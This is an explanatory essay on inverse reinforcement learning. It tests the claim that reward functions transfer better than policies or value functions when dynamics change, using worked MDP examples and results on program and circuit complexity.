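# The argument that reward functions are the most transferable description of a task

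## Policies, value functions, rewards and dynamics

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from a numerical score. The rule that sets the score is called the reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner watches an expert act and tries to infer which reward function the expert is maximising. One of the oldest arguments for IRL is that the expert's reward function still describes the task when the surroundings change, so the learner can use it to work out what to do even if the expert's actions are no longer useful. Evaluating this argument requires a few definitions, most of them from the theory of Markov decision processes.

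### The parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are the choices open to it. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state for each action in each state. The reward function scores what happens. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that for this assumption to hold, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

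In a small example, an agent starts in front of two doors in a building and can take either one. Door A leads to a treasure room and door B to an empty room. The agent receives a reward of 1, once, for being in the treasure room, and no other reward. The only action in each room is to leave, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

The reward in this building is a state-only reward because it depends only on which room the agent is in. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list two other forms: a reward can depend on a state and the action taken there, or on a state, the action and the next state. In every form, the reward should express the goal and leave the means to the agent. In the textbook chapter's chess example, a program should get its reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find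 a way to make them and still lose the game.

A reward function can still mix the goal with the dynamics. The same chapter describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans. If it searches for cans when its charge is low, the battery lasts with probability β and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each can it collects. With probability 1 − β, the battery dies, the robot has to be rescued, and the reward is −3. Suppose a successful search collects two cans on average. If β is 0.9, the expected reward for searching when the charge is low is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. With an older battery for which β is 0.5, it falls to −0.5. The goal and the reward on transitions are the same for both batteries, but the reward on state-action pairs differs because it averages over outcomes whose probabilities depend on the battery.

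### What a policy and a value function depend on

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards, starting either from a state (the state value, V) or from a state and a first action (the action value, Q). The value depends on the policy, so an agent that always takes door A has a value of 0.9 at the start, one that tosses a coin has 0.45, and one that always takes door B has 0. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same optimal value function (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

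The Bellman equation is the tool for computing these values. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent collects now plus the discounted value, on average, of the state it lands in next. For the optimal value function the agent takes whichever action makes that total largest:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the reward, P is the dynamics, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. We can solve the equation for the building by working backwards. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so its value is 1. The empty room's value is 0. The start gives no reward, so door A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and door B is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. The start therefore has a value of 0.9, and the optimal policy is to take door A.

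That calculation used the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor to produce the value function and the policy. A change in the dynamics can therefore change both the value function and the policy while the reward stays the same. This is the core of the transfer argument. It relies on the model's stipulation that reward and dynamics are separate, which lets one vary the dynamics and hold the reward fixed. The old battery gives some reason to question whether a real task can be separated this way.

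The two kinds of value function also differ in how an agent derives a policy from them. Gammelli and colleagues point out that an agent with the optimal state values still has to look one step ahead, using the dynamics to find out where each action leads and then comparing the resulting states. With the optimal action values, it just picks the action with the highest value, because those values already account for the dynamics of the first step.

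### Two ways to learn from an expert

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on recordings of an expert to fit a model that predicts the expert's action from the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the method to Pomerleau (1991) and to Bain and Sammut (1995). *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a formula for the idealised clone. In states the expert visits, the clone chooses each action with the expert's probability. In other states, which the recordings don't cover, it chooses among all the actions at random. Poor coverage causes trouble even when the environment stays the same, because small errors carry the clone into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes larger errors. Gammelli and colleagues discuss this problem, called covariate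 shift, at length. It differs from the failure in the transfer argument, where even a perfect copy of the expert may do badly.

IRL uses the same recordings to estimate a reward function. Arora and Doshi define the problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of expert trajectories, given an MDP with its reward missing. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and computing a good policy for it until both settle. The inferred reward may differ from the true one, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the appeal of IRL with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't tell it what to do at an intersection the expert never reached. An IRL learner might infer a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which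 applies anywhere in the city. Part of that advantage surely comes from describing roads by their speed limits and stop signs, and a clone given the same description could acquire some of the same habits. The example also involves unfamiliar places but familiar dynamics, so it supports the claim that rewards transfer to new places more than the claim that they transfer to changed dynamics.

Both methods need a model of the expert. People don't always take the best action, so an expert who does is a poor model of a person. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the usual alternative, which they trace to Ziebart. This expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the choice of action random. Such an expert is called soft-optimal, and chooses better actions more often but not always. The Bellman equation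 has the same form as before, except that a smooth maximum (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the action values) replaces the ordinary one. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its soft action value. In the building, with the bonus at its standard weight, door A is worth 0.9 and door B 0, so the expert takes door A with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or about 71 per cent. If the treasure is raised to 5, the probability rises to 99 per cent.

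The soft-optimal model is useful for IRL partly because it gives every demonstration some probability, even blunders, which Gleave and Toyer consider important for modelling humans. Under this model, how often the expert chooses each action also gives information about how much better one action is than another, which a perfect optimiser's choices would hide. However, the model makes a strong assumption about how the expert errs. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the key assumption that lets them infer a reward at all.

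### What counts as new dynamics

Hao and colleagues also state the transfer problem clearly. The learner observes the expert in a source environment and must act in a target environment. The two environments have the same states, actions and reward function but different dynamics. In their example, a driver demonstrates on a closed test track and a car must then drive on city streets.

Dynamics can change in several ways. One is a change in noise. In an exercise from Gammelli and colleagues' textbook, a drone crosses a grid containing a storm, and near the storm's centre the wind often pushes it in a random direction regardless of the command. Moving the storm changes the probabilities all over the grid, but the penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the goal stays the same. The layout can also change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017),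 Fu, Luo and Levine moved the walls of a small maze between training and testing, so that a wall blocked the route the agent had learned. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues mention the mass and friction of the objects a robot handles, and the road conditions in a driving simulator.

In an MDP, a change to the agent's own body usually counts as a change to its environment. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and for a robot that normally includes its motors, linkages and sensors. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests this kind of change with a simulated four-legged "ant" that learns to run forwards and then has to do so with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. The objective and the number of action components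 stay the same, but the commands have different effects, so the best gait changes. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes an ant with legs twice the usual length.

In all these cases the states and actions keep their names, so "Door A" is still an action after someone rebuilds the corridor behind it. Without these shared states and actions, the question of transfer could hardly arise, since neither an old policy nor an old reward function has an entry for a new state. Arora and Doshi therefore treat additional states as a separate difficulty, in which the learner must extend the reward to cover them.

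### Swapping the doors

One change swaps the doors, so that door A leads to the empty room and door B to the treasure. A milder change leaves the doors where they were, but door A leads to the treasure room only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise to the empty room.

| | Original doors | Doors swapped | Door A unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the treasure room / elsewhere | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
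| Action value of door A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Action value of door B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| State value of the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Best action | A | B | A |
| Copied policy earns | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Replanning with the same reward earns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

After the swap, the copied policy leads through door A into the empty room and earns 0. A learner with the reward function solves the Bellman equation again with the new dynamics, chooses door B, and earns 0.9. Villin and colleagues measure transfer by a similar shortfall. They take the best value attainable in the target environment and subtract the value of the policy that is optimal there for the learner's reward, computing both values under the expert's true reward and including the entropy bonus. The shortfall is 0 for the learner who replans with the true reward. The same subtraction for the copied policy gives 0.9.

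A copied policy still works after a change as long as the best action stays the same. In the unreliable door example, door A is noisier but is still the best choice.

A copied value function gives a mixed result. The old action values rank door A first, so an agent that follows them after the swap earns 0, like the clone. An agent with the old state values does as well as one with the reward. Those values are still correct, at 1 for the treasure room and 0 for the empty room, so the agent picks door B by looking one step ahead with the new dynamics. This works because the building is so small that the swap changes only the doors.

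Unlike copying, replanning also requires the learner to know the new dynamics, or find them out by trial and error, before it can use the reward. A learner with the right reward but the old floor plan will compute a value of 0.9 for door A, walk into the empty room and receive no reward.

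## The claim, its first statements and its premises

The learner who replanned in the building with the two doors already had the true reward, but the argument for IRL concerns a learner who has only watched an expert and must first infer the reward. Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng and Pieter Abbeel developed that argument in three papers published between 1998 and 2004.

### The first statements

Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) introduced IRL to machine learning. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. Russell cites studies of foraging bees, birdsong and the gaits of horses, as well as work by economists on a similar problem. Control engineers already knew a closely related problem, the inverse problem of optimal control. Lecture slides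 from McGill University (2024) trace it to Kalman, who posed it in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the problem for MDPs, giving three algorithms and describing all the rewards that fit a given policy. Later authors quote their statement that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The quoted sentence compares the reward function only with the policy.

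Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added the value function to the task descriptions that reward is supposed to improve on. They called the claim a "presupposition" on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests, and said that it therefore seemed natural to learn the reward when learning from an expert. They didn't argue for the presupposition or define its three adjectives. It at least fairly describes how people in the field work, since they normally write down a reward and leave the policy to an algorithm. But in that practice a designer supplies the reward, whereas Abbeel and Ng used the presupposition to motivate a method for rewards that nobody has written down.

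### Bees, drivers and moving arms

Ng and Russell had two uses for IRL in mind, one of them scientific. A foraging bee trades off nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and a biologist can't see how much weight the bee gives to each. Class slides on *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quote the paper's conclusion that the reward is "an unknown to be ascertained through empirical investigation".

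The other use was building agents. A designer may have only a rough idea of which reward would produce the behaviour they want. Ng and Russell gave the example of driving well, which Abbeel and Ng developed. A driver balances a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from the kerb and pedestrians, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. A reward function needs a number for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently write down the numbers. They reported that engineers usually adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating. In a footnote they granted that the reward is often easy to state in English. A driver may be maximising "personal happiness", for example, but a learning algorithm can't use that until someone expresses happiness as a function of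 the states.

The biologist uses IRL to find the bee's actual reward, so a different reward that produces the same flights is a wrong answer. The designer uses it to get good driving, so any reward that produces good driving is enough, at least on the roads where the demonstrations took place. If the roads or the car change, the designer needs a reward much closer to the driver's actual one, because a reward that worked in the old conditions may recommend different behavior in the new ones.

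Abbeel and Ng also pointed to biomechanics, where researchers had found that simple reward functions often suffice to explain complicated behaviour. For example, Hogan's minimum-jerk principle of 1984 explains primate limb movements as those that minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Another example is Uno and colleagues' 1989 minimum torque-change model of human arm movements.

This is decent evidence that a short reward can generate complicated behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour of people and animals generally comes from a short reward, since, as Abbeel and Ng noted, researchers usually constructed these rewards by hand, and presumably looked for simple ones. The two examples also suggest a difficulty with transfer. Jerk depends only on the path and timing of the movement, while torque also depends on the arm's mass and length. The two principles can therefore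 give similar predictions for a bare arm and different ones for an arm carrying a weight. Someone who had seen only the bare arm might be unable to tell which principle to apply to the weighted one.

### What Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the designer can list the features that matter, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights are unknown. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its expected discounted feature totals, so that the entry for collisions is the expected discounted number of time steps spent in a collision. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of the policy:

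value of π = w · μ(π)

Here w is the list of weights. Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. If the weights have length at most 1, then

| w · μ(π) − w · μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The learner's policy therefore scores within ε of the expert under the true reward. This inequality holds for all permitted weights, so the learner doesn't need to find the correct ones.

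The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, either a person picks a good policy from the collection or the learner mixes the policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average totals come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for a fixed ε and discount factor, the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows at a similar rate and, according to the McGill University slides, does not depend on the number of states or on how complicated the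 expert's policy is. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error.

This is a strong result about imitation, but it shows little about the reward. Although step 2 amounts to guessing the expert's reward, Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The guarantee depends only on matching the feature totals.

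The two-door building shows what this means for transfer. Abbeel and Ng allow features of actions as well as of states. Suppose the designer supplies one feature for being in the treasure room and another for going through door A, with true weights of 1 and 0. The expert takes door A, which gives totals of 0.9 for the treasure and 1 for the door. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always taking door B, which has totals of 0 and 0. The weights with the largest margin point from those totals towards the expert's, so they are about 0.67 for the treasure and 0.74 for the door. The optimal policy for these weights takes door A and matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops with its guarantee fully met.

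Then someone swaps the doors, and the learner replans with the weights it found. Door A is now worth 0.74, for the door alone, and door B is worth 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.60, for the treasure one step later. So the learner walks through door A into the empty room and earns a true reward of 0, as the clone did.

If the designer had supplied features for the two rooms and none for the doors, the same procedure would have given weights of about 0.71 for the treasure room and −0.71 for the empty room, and the learner would have followed the treasure to door B. The theorem covers both runs. The designer's choice of features determined whether the learned weights still led to the treasure after the swap.

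Abbeel and Ng's experiments didn't test transfer either. In a large grid world, their algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than three methods that imitated the expert's actions, but it learned and acted on the same grid. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible and staying in the middle lane, ignoring all other traffic. The algorithm reproduced every style in the same simulator. The learned weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was 0.23 for the car-hitting style and 0.009 for the middle-lane style, which had a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They also had no true reward to compare these weights with, because none had been specified.

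The class slides describe a similar outcome in one of Ng and Russell's experiments, on a continuous grid. The optimal policy for the fitted reward differed from the true optimal policy by 3 to 10 per cent, yet the two performed about equally well under the true reward. An error that doesn't affect performance in one environment may still reduce it in another, which this comparison could not have shown.

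A 2008 project came closer to testing whether a learned reward transfers to a new place. The McGill University slides describe how Abbeel and colleagues demonstrated driving in some parking lots, learned a reward with the same algorithm, and used it to plan routes through parking lots with different maps. The reward traded off factors such as driving in reverse, leaving the road and taking sharp curves. The experimenters tried a "nice" style, a "sloppy" one and one in which reversing was acceptable. The vehicle was the same, though, and people had picked features that would mean the same thing in any parking lot.

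### How the claim became a commonplace

Most students now meet the claim in a lecture. The McGill University slides keep the word "presupposition" but drop "robust", and add that the reward is often much more succinct than the optimal policy, especially in planning tasks. A diagram in University of Toronto slides labels the policy "typically very complex" and the reward "often fairly succinct". Peters and Neumann, in *Imitation Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend learning the teacher's goals as a more concise description of the behaviour.

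Slides from UT Austin (2021) compare the reward with recorded trajectories as well as with the policy and the value function. They call the reward "potentially transferable", and one reason they give for learning it is that one can always recover the policy or the value function from it. That is true only if one also has the dynamics, as the example of the learner with the old floor plan shows.

Several of these lecturers hedged with "often" or "potentially". Arora and Doshi's survey is more confident. Explaining why IRL generalises better, they write that even slight changes to the environment, such as a change in the noise of the transitions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function stays as transferable as before. The claim about policies is too strong as a general rule, since the copied policy was still the best one available when door A became unreliable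 in the building. The claim about rewards is correct for the true reward, but the passage is about "the learned reward function", which Arora and Doshi say a learner can use as it is in the same environment and as a useful basis in a mildly different one. A few pages later they point out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits the demonstrations, but they don't connect the two passages. A learner who inferred the zero reward could use it in any environment, but it would give the learner no reason to prefer one action to another.

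More recent authors tend to use the claim as motivation and then question it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the idea to Ng and Russell's paper, but says it is unclear whether an inferred reward transfers to new dynamics, because the expert's policy fits more than one reward. Villin and colleagues write that a reward can transfer "in principle". Gammelli and colleagues use their city-crossing robot to argue for IRL, but also call it an ill-posed problem.

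### Six premises

The full argument starts from an expert's behaviour in a source environment and ends with good performance in a target environment. It needs six premises:

1. The reward function is shorter than the policy.
2. The reward function stays fixed when the dynamics change.
3. The learner can plan in the target environment.
4. The expert's behaviour reveals the reward function.
5. The expert optimises in the way the learner assumes.
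6. A reward function can state the task.

Two claims rely on these premises. The first is that the true reward, if someone supplies it, is a succinct description of the task that carries over to new dynamics. This claim uses premises 1, 2, 3 and 6. It does not require an expert, because it does not depend on how the learner got the reward. The second claim, which needs all six premises, is that a reward that a learner infers from an expert's behaviour also carries over to new dynamics.

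The claim about a given reward is the easier one to defend. Its central premise, that the reward stays fixed, is true by stipulation in an MDP, although the example of the can-collecting robot is a reason to doubt that the reward can be cleanly separated from the environment in every real task.

The list includes a premise about shortness because the claim uses the word "succinct". Transfer doesn't depend on shortness, since a thousand-page reward function would transfer as well as a short one if the learner could read it. Shortness matters more for learning, because a learner with fewer numbers to estimate usually needs fewer demonstrations.

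The premise about planning is easy to overlook because early work on IRL took planning for granted. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner had the transition probabilities and an algorithm that returned the optimal policy for any reward. That was reasonable because their learner acted in the environment it had learned in, but the assumption may fail once the dynamics change.

The premise that a reward function can describe a task is a version of the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the view that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward function of the usual kind, which doesn't depend on earlier history, can express the task.

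Only the claim about an inferred reward depends on the premises about behaviour and about the expert, and the argument is most vulnerable there. The two premises are separate. Suppose the expert in the building wants the treasure but wrongly believes that it is behind door B. The premise about how the expert optimises is then false, and a learner who assumes that the expert knows what it is doing will infer a reward for reaching the empty room and look for that room wherever it goes. Even a flawless expert's behaviour may not reveal the reward. In the run of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the expert made no mistakes, but its behaviour fitted a reward for door A as well as it fitted a reward for treasure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of models of the expert, the optimal policies for a reward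 learned under one set of dynamics are not guaranteed to be right under another.

This division also explains why the success of 2004 could not settle the matter. Abbeel and Ng's theorem does not require the expert's behaviour to reveal the reward, because matching the expert's feature totals is enough. Abbeel and Ng also wrote that imagining an optimal expert may help but that they did not require one. If the expert drives badly, the learner will drive about equally badly. The theorem can do without both premises because it guarantees only that the learner will do as well as the expert in the expert's own environment. The guarantee no longer holds when the learner leaves that environment, because the expert's totals don't show how well anyone could do under the new dynamics.

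### The most transferable of three

The word "most" makes the claim a comparison, and Abbeel and Ng compared the reward only with the policy and the value function. The reward could transfer better than both and still transfer badly, and some other description of the task could transfer better than all three.

Even among the three, the reward does not always transfer better than the others, since the old state values did just as well after the door swap. Another candidate is the expert's feature totals, which were all that Abbeel and Ng's own guarantee relied on. If the features are the two rooms, the expert's totals are 0.9 for the treasure room and 0 for the empty one, and an agent that tries to match them after the swap will take door B. A description in English is also a candidate. In their footnote about happiness, Abbeel and Ng allow that a task may be easy to state in English and hard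 to write as a reward. "Get to the treasure room" is as short as any reward function for the building, and it also still works after the swap, although an agent can follow it only if it knows which state the words refer to.

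## Whether a reward is shorter than a policy

The first premise of the argument for IRL is that the reward function is shorter than the policy. Whether this is true depends on how one measures length, which could be the number of entries in a table, characters in the shortest program, or gates in a circuit. For a learner, the number of examples each description requires also matters.

### Counting entries in a table

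The difference in length between a reward and a policy is easiest to count in the grid world where Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm. The grid has 128 by 128 cells, so a policy written as a table needs 16,384 entries, each giving the compass direction to try from one cell. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave every cell in a region the same reward, which was zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive number otherwise. The reward function therefore consists of 64 weights, of which only about six are non-zero.

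Much of the difference between 16,384 and 64 comes from the regions. Without them, a reward table would also need one entry per cell, and each entry would be a real number, whereas each entry in the policy table is one of four directions. Abbeel and Ng also supplied the regions as known features, so the learner didn't have to discover them.

The same 64 regions that could express the reward exactly could express the policy only roughly. Two of the methods in the experiment shortened the policy to a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most frequent action in that region, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Neither ever reached the expert's performance, because the best direction can vary from cell to cell within a region. This supports the premise, but Abbeel and Ng had generated the grid's rewards to fit the regions.

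The shorter description also took fewer demonstrations to learn. Abbeel and Ng plotted each method's score, as a fraction of the expert's, against the number of demonstrations, from 1 to 100,000. Their IRL algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, and it needed even fewer when they told it which regions had non-zero rewards. The other methods needed far more. The simplest copied the expert's action in each cell and moved at random in cells where it hadn't seen the expert. With few demonstrations, it did worse than the two methods that used one rule per region.

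Abbeel and Ng's theory links the number of demonstrations to the number of features, k. To come within ε of the expert's score with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations. The discount factor in the grid was 0.99, so no policy can score more than 100. Suppose the learner may fall short by at most 10, with 95 per cent probability. The formula then asks for about 100,000 demonstrations with 64 features and about 6,600 with six. Since a few were enough in practice, the formula is very pessimistic here, but it does show why a shorter list of weights helps.

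The comparison favoured IRL in one respect, because the IRL learner had the dynamics and a planning program as well as the demonstrations. The methods that copied actions had neither the dynamics nor a planner. A fair count of what each learner needed would include both.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity gives a common measure of length for rewards, dynamics and policies. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. We write K(R) for the complexity of the reward, K(P) for that of the dynamics, and K(π*) for that of an optimal policy. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant.

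Anyone who has programs for the reward and the dynamics can build a program for an optimal policy. They add a planner, which solves the Bellman equation for whatever reward and dynamics it receives, and a few lines that return the best action in the current state. If several actions tie, the program returns the first. This program may not be the shortest one for the policy, but the shortest one can't be longer, so

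K(π*) ≤ K(R) + K(P) + K(planner) + c

where the constant c covers the extra lines and the discount factor. Moving K(R) to the other side gives

K(π*) − K(R) ≤ K(P) + K(planner) + c

The reward can therefore be shorter than the policy by at most the combined length of the dynamics and the planner, plus a constant. One planner works for every finite MDP, so the reward can be much shorter than the policy only if the dynamics are long.

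A few lines of code can describe the dynamics of Abbeel and Ng's grid, in which the agent moves one cell in the chosen direction 70 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. The optimal policy has 16,384 entries, but a short program containing the 64 reward weights, those few lines and a planner can compute it. Measured by program length, the policy is longer than the reward by perhaps a page of code.

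In a city full of traffic, where the dynamics are complicated, the reward can be shorter than the policy by a much wider margin. But this helps a learner only if it already has the dynamics and a planner. If it must first learn how traffic behaves, it still has to learn a long description.

One can also go in the other direction and turn a policy into a reward. Take a policy π that names a single action in every state. Let the reward R_π pay 1 whenever the agent takes the action that π names, and 0 whenever it takes another. A program for R_π only has to run the program for π and compare the result with the agent's action, so

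K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c

Suppose every run lasts the same number of steps, or never ends. An agent that follows π collects 1 on every step, the most any agent could collect, wherever its actions lead. π is therefore optimal for R_π under any dynamics, and replanning with R_π in a new environment gives back the old policy.

In the building with two doors, the action-matching reward for the original expert gives 1 for going through door A and 1 for leaving the room behind it. After someone swaps the doors, an agent that replans with this reward still goes through door A and, like the clone, gets none of the task's true reward.

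So every such policy has a reward that is about as short as the policy or shorter, explains it perfectly and transfers no better than the policy does. A learner that looks for the shortest reward consistent with the expert's behaviour may therefore not find the expert's goal. According to a related proof, simplicity also cannot separate an expert's goals from its errors. The premise that rewards are shorter than policies supports the argument for IRL only if the short reward also captures the expert's goal.

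In some tasks the right reward is longer than the policy. For example, a cashier in a shop that sells 10,000 products can follow a one-line policy of scanning every item. The shop's reward is the money it takes in, and a program for that reward has to contain the price of every product. If the prices follow no pattern, that program can't be much shorter than the price list. A reward of 1 for each item scanned would be shorter and lead to the same behaviour, but it is equivalent to the action-matching reward.

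Now suppose the till slows down just before closing time, and the cashier can scan only half the items in each basket. To bring in the most money, the cashier should scan the most expensive items first, which requires the price list. Only the longer description transfers here, and nobody could have learned it by watching the cashier scan everything.

### Simple rewards with hard policies

Program length doesn't measure running time. The short program for the grid policy has to solve the whole grid before it can output a single move, which may be too slow for an agent that has to act. Circuits give a measure that accounts for this computation. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate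 can take any number of inputs and the circuit's size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Functions in AC0 are easy in the sense that a computer with enough parallel parts can evaluate them in a fixed number of steps.

An early result of this kind counted straight-line pieces instead of gates, since a common type of neural network computes functions made of such pieces. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task whose state is a number between 0 and 1, most easily pictured as a string of binary digits. Every step removes the first digit and shifts the others one place to the left. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the first digit is 1. It has two actions, one of which does nothing further. The other also flips the digit in place H of the new string (ignoring carries), for a small penalty.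 H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. A digit flipped to 1 now will reach the front and earn the reward about H steps later.

The dynamics for each action have at most three straight pieces, but the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 when γ is 0.9. Dong and colleagues also proved that, for a policy made of straight pieces, the number of pieces needed to earn at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward grows exponentially with H.

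Yet the optimal policy fits in one line of code: flip when digit H + 1 is 0. A circuit that receives the digits separately needs only one NOT gate. The policy is complicated mainly for a neural network that receives the state as one number. Counting pieces can therefore give a very different answer from counting gates or characters. Dong and colleagues also point out that the dynamics may be more complicated than the value function, which happens when part of the state behaves intricately but doesn't affect the reward.

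*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity by the circuits needed to compute a function. In its simplest example, the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward is 1 when every bit is 0. The reward and the dynamics are both in AC0, the class of functions computable by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits. The optimal value function is not, because the agent can reach the reward only if the number of 1s is even, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that telling odd from even is outside AC0.

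However, the optimal policy in this example is also simple. The agent should flip the first two 1s, and if the number of 1s is odd, its actions make no difference. The example shows that a reward can be simpler than a value function, but it doesn't support the claim that a reward is simpler than a policy.

Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to reproduce the reward, the dynamics and an estimate of the optimal action values in five simulated robot tasks. In every task, the errors were much larger for the action values than for the reward or the dynamics. Zhu and colleagues didn't try to fit the policies.

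Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a large gap in complexity between rewards and policies. In their task, the state contains a logical formula with n clauses and n true-or-false variables. The agent first chooses whether to continue or to give up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If it continues, it sets the variables one by one, then receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

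Checking a finished assignment is easy, and both the reward and the dynamics are in AC0. But the agent should continue only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is the 3-SAT problem. Choosing the right first move is therefore NP-complete, as is computing its value, so no method can do either in polynomial time for every formula unless P = NP.

This policy still has a short program, since a loop that tries every assignment takes only a few lines, but the program runs for a very long time. Having the reward doesn't remove the difficulty, because a planner that uses it must solve the same 3-SAT problem before choosing the first move. A learner might infer such a reward easily and still be unable to act on it.

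Feng and Zhong also constructed a task in which the policy is as easy to compute as the reward. The state contains a circuit whose gates have no values yet. Each action computes the value of one gate if its inputs are ready, and the agent is rewarded once the output gate has the value 1. The reward, the dynamics and the optimal policy are all in AC0. The value function is harder because computing it requires predicting the circuit's output, which is a P-complete problem. A computer can solve such a problem in polynomial time but probably can't speed it up much by working in parallel.

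| Task | Reward and dynamics | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting binary digits | A few straight pieces | 2^(H+1) straight pieces | Fractal |
| Flipping pairs of bits | In AC0 | Flip the first two 1s | Not in AC0 |
| Satisfying a formula | In AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit | In AC0 | In AC0 | P-complete |

The gap Zhu and colleagues had proved seemed to Feng and Zhong too small to matter much for deep learning, because neural networks with a fixed number of layers can represent both sides of it. Feng and Zhong also wrote that neither earlier paper considers policies, which overlooks Dong and colleagues' theorem. They suggested that the reward and dynamics may be the easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. Neither of their tasks shows this whole ranking. In the formula task, the policy is harder than the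 reward and dynamics but no easier than the value function, and in the circuit task, only the value function is hard. The theorems don't show how common such gaps are.

### Judging and writing in language models

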